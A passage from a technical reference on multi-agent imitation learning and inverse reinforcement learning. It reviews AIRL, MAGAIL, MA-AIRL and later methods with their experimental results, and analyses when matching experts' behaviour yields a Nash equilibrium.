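The learner's policy π is known, so the discriminator only has to learn $f$. At convergence $D$ is still 0.5, but this now implies $f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the myopic reward described earlier. In a single-decision problem, the optimal $f$ has this value for every learner in the table. In longer problems, it also includes the log of the ratio of the expert's state visitation frequency to the learner's, which vanishes as the learner's policy approaches the expert's.

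Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), also changes the learner's reward to

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1-D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s).$$

The average of the last term is the entropy, so AIRL's learner maximises $f$ plus causal entropy with β = 1, the same weight as in the single-agent objective.

However, the myopic reward may fail in a new environment. To separate the reward from the effects of the environment, Fu, Luo and Levine add a potential shaping term:

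$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Both $g$ and $h$ are neural networks. $h$ can absorb the shaping, so $g$ can represent the reward. $g$ provably equals the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and every state is linked to every other in the sense defined earlier for state-only rewards.

The captain's reward does not meet these conditions because it depends on whether the ship steers or drifts. Even a perfectly trained $g$ would therefore contain the same undetectable error as the state-only reward calculated earlier.

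The method works well on small problems that meet the conditions. In random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, a state-only $g$ recovered the true reward. When $g$ could also depend on the action, the method learned a shaped reward, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random after the transitions changed.

A harder test used a four-legged robot that had learned to run. Fu, Luo and Levine disabled and shrank its two front legs and trained a new policy on the reward inferred from the intact robot. The new policy scored 130, well above the −59 of a GAIL policy transferred without retraining but far below the 316 of a policy trained on the true reward.

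If the environment stays the same, AIRL and GAIL perform about equally well, and the state-only restriction can make AIRL perform worse. On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, it reduced AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892.

### Matching all the experts at once

Theorem 6 compares each learner with its own expert when the other agents are all experts, but those other experts are not available during training. Recordings cannot replace them, because a recording shows only what the experts did in the states they reached, not what they would do in the different states a learner's actions can lead to.

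Song and colleagues' algorithm, multi-agent GAIL (MAGAIL), lets all the learners act together and compares their joint behaviour with the experts'. Proposition 7 justifies the substitution. With the regulariser $\psi_{\mathrm{GA}}$ for each agent and β = 0,

$$\arg\min_\pi\sum_{i=1}^N\psi_i^*\big(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_{\pi_i,\pi_{E_{-i}}}\big) = \arg\min_\pi\sum_{i=1}^N\psi_i^*\big(\rho_{\pi_E}-\rho_\pi\big) = \pi_E.$$

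Up to a constant, each term is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is minimized only when the two occupancy measures are equal. The expert policies minimize every term on both sides. Conversely, if learner $i$ matches its expert's frequencies for every state and action, the ratio of those frequencies determines its policy in every state the experts visit. Both problems therefore have the same solution.

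The two objectives can still differ before training reaches that solution. Suppose that two expert tug captains always pull, with γ = 0.5. The first learner also always pulls, but the second pulls only half the time. The first learner would be indistinguishable from its own expert if its partner were an expert too. With the second learner as its partner, it spends 1.33 discounted steps at sea instead of 1, so the best discriminator gives $D = 0.43$ for pulling at sea and 0.60 for being in port. The first learner's reward therefore keeps changing as its partner learns, even though its own policy already matches its expert's.

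The argument also assumes that the experts choose their actions independently. If two friends toss one coin and both go to café A on heads and café B on tails, each is at A half the time and they always meet. Two learners who each choose a café independently at 50/50 would meet only half the time, yet separate discriminators couldn't distinguish them from the friends. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) criticizes MAGAIL and its successor, MA-AIRL, for this problem, which it attributes to their independent discriminators. *MIMIC-D* (2025), a method for coordinating agents that act separately, cites MAGAIL for the claim that matching each agent's occupancy measure individually is sufficient, but that claim can be relied on only if the experts act independently.

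### The MAGAIL loop and its three variants

Each round of MAGAIL proceeds as follows.

1. All the learners act together in the game, which produces a batch of states and actions.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of the same size from the expert recordings.
3. Each discriminator $D_i$ takes a step that raises its score for telling expert $i$ from learner $i$.
4. For each agent, the algorithm updates an estimate of the value of the state. This estimate may use the other agents' actions.
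5. Each learner takes a small step towards actions that did better than the estimate predicted, with the reward from its own discriminator.

The value estimate reduces the noise in step 5, because part of what happens to an agent depends on the others. Each policy uses only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act separately after training. Song and colleagues list the discriminators among the algorithm's outputs as reward functions, but after perfect training these rewards would each be constant, as in GAIL.

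The multi-agent algorithm has three variants, which differ in what they assume about the rewards. The centralised variant assumes that all the agents share one reward, so it trains a single discriminator. The decentralised variant makes no assumption about how the rewards are related and trains one discriminator per agent. These discriminators still affect each other indirectly, because the agents share an environment.

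The third variant is for two agents with opposite rewards. Write $v(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the first agent's expected reward, and $v_E$ for its value when both experts play. If the experts play an equilibrium, then

$$v(\pi_1,\pi_{E_2}) \le v_E \le v(\pi_{E_1},\pi_2),$$

because neither expert can do better by changing its policy alone. The discriminator should therefore give high rewards when expert 1 faces learner 2 and low rewards when learner 1 faces expert 2. (The text of the paper names the wrong pair for the second case.) Such matches would again need experts who can play, so the algorithm pairs recorded expert trajectories with learner trajectories instead.

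### The 2018 experiments

Song and colleagues tested MAGAIL on simple simulated games in which the agents are particles. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In cooperative communication, an immobile speaker that observes the goal has to guide a mobile listener that does not. Each demonstration started from random positions and lasted 50 steps, and the adversarial methods began from policies trained by behavioural cloning. The table gives the average true reward, to which the learners had no access.

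| Method | Navigation, 200 demonstrations | Navigation, 400 demonstrations | Communication, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −13.5 | −13.5 | −6.2 |
| Centralised MAGAIL | −23.1 | −15.3 | −7.1 |
| Decentralised MAGAIL | −25.6 | −15.6 | −8.1 |
| Separate GAIL | −39.2 | −18.8 | −11.1 |
| Behavioural cloning | −43.1 | −25.8 | −13.3 |
| Random | −128.1 | −128.1 | −62.5 |

The separate GAIL baseline trains one agent at a time among clones of the other experts, then puts the trained agents together. This is close to what Theorem 6 requires, except that cloned policies replace the experts' real ones. The baseline's poor result with 200 demonstrations suggests that imperfect clones do more harm than matching all agents jointly, as MAGAIL does. With 400 demonstrations, the clones are better and most of the gap between the two methods disappears.

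In navigation with 200 demonstrations, the 20-point difference between centralised MAGAIL and cloning is about ten times its standard error over the 100 test episodes. The difference between the centralised and decentralised variants is only about 1.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence that assuming a shared reward helps. These standard errors do not include variation between training runs.

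The evidence from competitive games is weaker. Song and colleagues tested each method against a cloned opponent. In Keep-Away, the agent trying to reach the landmark scored 28.7 with decentralised MAGAIL, 26.6 with the centralised variant and 24.2 with cloning. Rewards varied by about 20 from one episode to the next, so even the gap between decentralised MAGAIL and cloning is only about 1.6 standard errors. Song and colleagues conclude that choosing a suitable assumption about the rewards is important for good performance, which is plausible, but these scores do not establish it.

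The last task tested adaptation. Several two-legged walkers carried a long plank together. The experts demonstrated on flat ground with heavy weights, but the learners had to walk over bumps with lighter weights, where it is easy to use too much force. With ten demonstrations, the centralised MAGAIL agents failed 26.2% of the time, compared with 39.8% for cloning. Because the MAGAIL agents practised in the new environment and the cloned agents did not, the comparison reflects the value of practice at least as much as the value of the objective.

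### MA-AIRL and the 2019 experiments

MAGAIL inherits GAIL's lack of a usable reward, and Yu and colleagues extended AIRL to several agents to correct this. Their method, MA-AIRL, gives each agent a structured discriminator,

$$D_i = \frac{\exp f_i}{\exp f_i + \pi_i(a_i\mid s)}, \qquad f_i = g_i(s,a_i) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s),$$

and trains all the discriminators and policies in alternation, as MAGAIL does. Each learner's reward is either $f_i - \log\pi_i$, as in AIRL, or the reward estimate $g_i$ alone. Here $g_i$ may depend on the action, so the single-agent proof that a state-only reward removes the shaping does not apply.

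Yu and colleagues derive their algorithm from logistic stochastic best response equilibrium and the pseudolikelihood, in which each agent responds to the others' actual actions. But the policies in the practical algorithm depend only on the state, so the learners cannot correlate their actions, even though that equilibrium can require it. The algorithm is therefore closer to a quantal response equilibrium, in which agents respond independently, than its derivation suggests.

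The experiments used 200 demonstrations of 50 steps and started from cloned policies. In cooperative navigation, MA-AIRL scored −47.5, MAGAIL −52.8 and the experts −43.2. The scores are on a different scale from the 2018 scores. In cooperative communication, both methods came within 0.1 of the experts' −12.7.

In Keep-Away, each learner played against an expert. When two experts played each other, the agent trying to reach the target scored −6.80. The agent trained with MA-AIRL scored −6.79, and the one trained with MAGAIL scored −6.98. When the methods trained the adversary instead, the expert agent scored −7.37 against MA-AIRL's adversary and −6.92 against MAGAIL's. Yu and colleagues count the lower score as a win for MA-AIRL because its adversary was harder to beat. But if the aim is to imitate the expert adversary, MAGAIL did better, because its score was closer to the −6.80 between experts.

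More importantly, MA-AIRL learned rewards that correlated better with the true ones. In Keep-Away, the average Pearson correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.694 for MA-AIRL and 0.445 for MAGAIL. In cooperative navigation, MAGAIL's correlation began high but fell sharply during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. The theory predicts this, because MAGAIL's discriminators become uninformative as the learners improve.

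A correlation of 0.694 is still far from recovering the reward. It also measures agreement in the original game, where even a heavily shaped reward could score well. The experiments did not include an equivalent of the robot with disabled legs, which would have tested whether the rewards remain useful when the game changes.

### Results since 2025

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAMQL, a method without a discriminator. For each agent, MAMQL learns a value $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ that averages over the other agents' actions under their current policies. The agent's policy is a soft choice based on these values, and subtracting the discounted soft value of the next state from them gives the reward. This is single-agent inference in each agent's induced MDP, with the learners' current policies in place of the experts'. MAMQL fits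 the values to the recordings with IQ-Learn's objective, so it does not need to train a policy and a classifier against each other.

They compared it with MA-AIRL on three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour and more valuable purple ones that both agents must collect together. The second task is Overcooked, and in the third, four cars must cross an intersection without colliding. The table gives average returns, which are per agent for Gems.

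| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn with joint actions | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| Behavioural cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL nearly matched the experts on two tasks and reached just over half their score on Overcooked. It needed between 4,000 and 13,000 training episodes. Haynam and colleagues list 100,000 for MA-AIRL on every task, but this looks like a limit on training rather than the number of episodes it needed, because MA-AIRL did not learn a good policy on any of them.

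MA-AIRL scored surprisingly low, doing worse than cloning on two tasks and no better on the third, although in Yu and colleagues' experiments it started from a cloned policy. Haynam and colleagues report tuning the methods thoroughly, so the result probably reflects the difficulty of adversarial training rather than a limit of the underlying objective. Their experts were all trained programs, and they note that human biases may not fit the soft-choice model.

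Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the adversarial approach but use symmetry to try to make better use of the data. Many tasks look the same after a rotation or reflection. If robots should move towards each other in one layout, they should do the same when we turn the whole scene by 90 degrees. The method therefore adds rotated and reflected copies of each demonstration to the discriminators' training data.

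Tian and colleagues added this to both MAGAIL and MA-AIRL in three cooperative tasks with 5 to 20 agents. They report that the original methods got worse as the number of agents grew, and that the symmetric versions outperformed them at every number tested. On real wheeled robots, the symmetric version of MA-AIRL reduced the total distance, their measure of performance, by 13% in a gathering task and 17% in a pursuit task. The approach depends on the task actually being symmetric. If a room has a door on only one side, for example, a rotated demonstration could teach the robots to drive towards a wall instead of the door.

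No common benchmark exists for ranking all these methods. MAMQL has the strongest direct result against MA-AIRL, but Tian and colleagues used different tasks, all of them cooperative. MAGAIL is still used as a baseline, for example in *MIMIC-D*. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an interactive method, which clearly outperforms behavioural cloning on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4. A policy that scores well with familiar partners may still be exploited by a new opponent, a weakness that *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes for both cloning and GAIL in general games.

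## Whether imitating the experts gives an equilibrium

Learners can reproduce everything in the recordings and still leave one of their number with a good reason to behave differently. Researchers therefore measure imitation in two ways. The value gap is the most that any agent loses because the learners act in place of the experts:

$$\mathrm{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]\Big).$$

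The Nash gap is the most that any one agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i\max_{\hat\pi_i}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}[r_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]\Big).$$

For independent policies, the Nash gap is zero exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, neither gap can exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$.

The two tugs show how the measures can disagree. Suppose that the expert captains always pull, with γ = 0.5. (Numerical examples in this section without a named source are original to this reference.)

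| Chance that each learner pulls | Value to each learner | Value gap | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Learners who always idle are at an equilibrium, but a worse one than the experts'. The opposite failure, a large Nash gap with no value gap, is harder to notice because it doesn't affect the learners' scores when they play only with one another.

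### Why a single agent has neither gap

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator that recommends actions to several agents, as a navigation app does to drivers. They split an agent's gain from ignoring the recommendations into three parts. For independent policies, the split is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] ={}& \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{-i}}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{E_{-i}}}[r_i]}_{\text{effect of the others' responses}}\\ &+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi_i,\pi_{E_{-i}}}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_i]}_{\text{gain against the experts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]}_{\text{loss from imitation}}.\end{aligned}$$

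If the experts are at an equilibrium, the gain against the experts is at most zero. If the learners match the experts' occupancy measure, the loss from imitation is zero, because the expected reward depends only on that measure.

When $N = 1$, there are no other agents to respond, so the effect of their responses is also zero. A learner that exactly matches an optimal expert therefore has no gap of either kind. It may behave absurdly in states the expert never visited, but no other agent can force it into them. No plan that passes through those states can do better than the expert's, because the expert could have followed that plan too and is already optimal. Tang and colleagues also prove that, for one agent, the value gap equals the learner's regret minus the expert's, where regret is the most an agent could gain by changing its policy.

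With several agents, the effect of agent $i$ leaving the usual path depends on how the others respond, and the recordings may contain no examples of those responses.

### Exact imitation with a large Nash gap

Tang and colleagues prove this with a game for two agents who share a reward. In a slightly simplified form, each agent has three actions, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the game goes as follows.

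1. At the start, both experts play $a_1$. This leads to a lower branch, where nobody ever earns anything. If agent 1 plays $a_2$ instead, the pair enters a gate.
2. At the gate, the upper branch opens only if agent 1 plays $a_2$ and agent 2 plays $a_1$. All other combinations lead to the lower branch.
3. In the upper branch, both agents earn 1 at every step.

The experts never go to the gate, but their policies also specify that both would play $a_3$ there. These policies form an equilibrium because, although agent 1 can enter the gate alone, agent 2 then plays $a_3$ and the upper branch stays shut.

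Now suppose that the learners copy the experts everywhere except at the gate, where both play $a_1$. Their occupancy measure is identical to the experts', so the value gap is zero for every possible reward. But agent 1 can now play $a_2$ twice and reach the upper branch at step 2, which is worth

$$\sum_{t=2}^{\infty}\gamma^t = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

That is 8.1 when γ = 0.9 and 98 when γ = 0.99. *Matching Multiple Experts* adapts the game to discounted rewards in the same way, but also gives a reward of 1 at the gate. Agent 1 could then gain by entering the gate even against the experts, so this calculation uses the original reward of zero.

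More recordings would not help, because none of them would include the gate. A learner that gives all its actions equal probability in unfamiliar states, a common default, would still leave a gap of 2.7 when γ = 0.9. MAGAIL has the same weakness, because its discriminators compare only the behaviour that occurs. Agent 1's change of policy benefits both agents here, but in a game with opposed interests such a change could harm the other agent.

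### When the experts visit every state

*Matching Multiple Experts* proves that exact matching recovers the equilibrium if the experts visit every state. An occupancy measure determines the policy in every visited state, so the learners' policies then equal the experts' policies in all states.

The learners must match the experts' actions as well as how often they visit each state. The paper gives a game with three states and a shared reward in which both experts always play $a_1$ and earn an average of 2/3 per step. If one learner always plays $a_2$, the pair visits each state exactly as often as the experts do but earns −1 at every step. The Nash gap is then at least $\tfrac{5}{3}/(1-\gamma)$, or 16.7 when γ = 0.9. Methods that imitate only a sequence of states therefore have no general guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, even with full coverage.

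Full coverage may also be of little practical use if the experts visit some states very rarely. Tang and colleagues assume that the experts spend at least a fraction $p$ of their time in each state. Let ε be the learners' average error in the states that the experts visit, $H$ the number of steps, and $u$ a limit on how much one joint action can change an agent's total reward. The learners' regret then exceeds the experts' by at most an amount of order

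$$\frac{\varepsilon\,u\,H}{p}.$$

Tang and colleagues construct a game where the difference is this large, and note that $1/p$ can grow exponentially with $H$. The bound is the same for behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, whereas for the value gap, practice in the environment improves the bound from order $\varepsilon H^2$ to order $\varepsilon H$. Practice lets the learners find out where their actions lead, but not how the experts would have responded there.

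An example adapted from *Matching Multiple Experts* shows that even a small imitation error can prevent an equilibrium. Player 1 can reach a certain state by a shortcut at step 1 or by a detour at step 51. The game then stays in that state, where player 2 decides at each step whether player 1 earns 1 or −1. Player 2 earns 1 for choosing −1 and nothing otherwise, so the expert player 1 takes the detour to delay the losses.

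Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the learner in player 2's role makes the wrong choice only in the final state. Because the experts reach that state so late, the average error is only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 2. Player 1 could then raise its expected discounted reward by 8.95 by taking the shortcut. The experts visit every state in this game, so an exact match would have left no gap.

### Dominant strategies and stable best responses

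Imitation fails in the shortcut game because a small change in player 2's average behaviour completely changes player 1's best response. *Matching Multiple Experts* measures this sensitivity with a function δ. If the other agents' joint policy is within ε of the experts', on average over the states the experts visit, then every best response of agent $i$ is within $\delta(\varepsilon)$ of expert $i$'s policy. Distances are sums of absolute differences in action probabilities, so δ is at most 2.

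If no learner's own error exceeds ε, the paper's argument gives

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{2N\varepsilon + \delta\big((N-1)\varepsilon\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The printed bound has $\delta(\varepsilon)$ without the factor $N-1$, which makes no difference for two agents. With more agents, the others' errors can add up, and the factor allows for this.

The δ term disappears if each expert's policy is a dominant strategy, meaning a best response to whatever the others do. An example is bidding what an item is worth to you in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The bound is then $2N\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. An agent can gain no more than it would by returning to its expert's policy, and the recordings cover the states where that policy leads, so we don't need to assume anything about the unvisited states. The proof gives $2N-1$ in place of $2N$, so with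 one agent the bound becomes the ordinary cloning bound, $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

Dominance is a strong assumption because it removes most of the strategic interaction. It fails in Tang and colleagues' game, where playing $a_3$ at the gate is not agent 1's best response to $a_1$. Even with dominance, the bound is useful only for accurate learners. For two agents with γ = 0.9, the bound is 400ε. No gap can exceed 20, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05.

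Without dominance, we have to work out δ for each game. *Matching Multiple Experts* proves that no δ below the maximum of 2 works for every game where exact matching is sufficient. It also proves that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even in a one-shot, two-player game with known rewards.

### Zero-sum games and questions to the experts

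Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, analyse cloning in two-player zero-sum games, and define the Nash gap as the sum of the two players' possible gains. With $n$ recordings, $S$ states and $A$ actions, they bound the gap of the cloned policies, apart from logarithms, by an amount of order

$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S A}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $C$ compares how often a player who responds optimally to the learned policies would visit each state with how often the experts do. If the best response leads to a state that the experts never visit, $C$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

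Freihaut and colleagues prove that no other method can avoid this problem with recordings alone. Their proof uses a family of games that differ only in which action is safe at a gate. The experts never reach the gate, so the recordings don't show which action is safe. With three actions, any learner chooses an unsafe one two thirds of the time on average over the family, and the opponent can then exploit it for the rest of the game. The gap is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ even with unlimited recordings. Knowing the transitions doesn't help, because each pair of actions leads to a different state and the learner can't tell which of these states are bad.

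They also remark that cloning should work well when each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's. A later paper, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), shows that this is too optimistic. It gives a game with three states in which player 2 first chooses between a quiet state, where neither player earns anything, and a guessing game that favours player 1. Suppose that in the guessing game both players choose heads or tails, and player 1 gains 1 if they match and loses 0.5 if they don't. An expert player 1 would choose heads or tails with equal probability and earn 0.25 per round on average, so an expert player 2 chooses the quiet state.

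The recordings therefore contain no guessing games, and a learner in player 1's role might always choose heads. Player 2 can then enter, choose tails every time and win 0.5 per round. Entering is not a best response to the expert, so it doesn't affect the version of $C$ that considers only best responses, which can be finite while the learner remains exploitable. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that uses only recordings, some game of this kind leaves a gap of at least $(H-1)/60$ after $H$ steps.

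One remedy is to ask the experts what they would do in states that the recordings don't cover. Tang and colleagues' BLADES algorithm queries the experts in the states that every possible deviation would reach, which takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of states. The first Freihaut paper proposes MURMAIL, which trains an opponent to reach states where the learner differs most from the expert and queries the expert there. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ queries to bring the gap below ε. MAIL-WARM, from the later paper, explores the game before it trains the learners and reduces this to order $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving ε multiplies the number of queries by 4 instead of 256. Viano and colleagues use linear function approximation to extend guarantees for imitation to games with too many states to list. All the interactive methods need experts who can answer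 hypothetical questions, so they can't be used with animals or old recordings.

### What entropy in the experts' behaviour changes

The counterexamples rely on experts who never try certain actions, but soft-optimal experts give every action a positive probability, as in the equilibrium formula that Virk and colleagues use for zero-sum games. Any state reachable through some sequence of joint actions therefore has a positive chance of appearing in the recordings. In Tang and colleagues' game, soft-optimal experts would occasionally enter the gate, and the recordings would show how they behave there.

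Together, the papers' theorem on full coverage and the form of the soft-optimal policy imply that exact matching recovers the policies of soft-optimal experts in every reachable state. The papers do not prove this result, but the inference is short because unreachable states cannot affect anyone's reward.

The recovered policies form a quantal response equilibrium, which generally has a nonzero Nash gap. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends measuring exploitability in the game without the entropy bonus. If an expert maximises reward plus β times entropy, changing its policy can raise its reward by at most β times the entropy it gives up. With $k$ actions, the experts' Nash gap is therefore at most $\beta\log k/(1-\gamma)$. In the one-shot matching game where both players choose A 93% of the time, a player who switched to always choosing A would earn 2.79 instead of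 2.61, a gap of 0.18. To assess the learners fairly, one should subtract the experts' gap from theirs, as Tang and colleagues do when they compare regrets.

Entropy may also make best responses more stable. *Matching Multiple Experts* tested this in a game of tag on a 2 by 3 grid by adding errors to the equilibrium policies and computing the responses. A higher entropy weight tended to reduce δ, although the paper cautions that the Nash gap need not fall too. However, a real opponent may be an exact maximiser, whose response can still change abruptly.

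With finite data, the guarantee of coverage can be of little use. Suppose the experts reach a gate only by taking an action whose soft value is 5 below that of the one alternative. At β = 1 they take it about once in 150 recordings, so a set of 1,000 recordings will almost certainly include the gate. At β = 0.5 they take it about once in 22,000, so there is a 96% chance that all 1,000 recordings miss the gate. If the gate lies behind two such actions in a row, the experts reach it about once in 500 million recordings at β = 0.5. An action may have a low value because the other experts would respond to it harshly, and then the recordings are least likely to include the responses that discourage a deviation.
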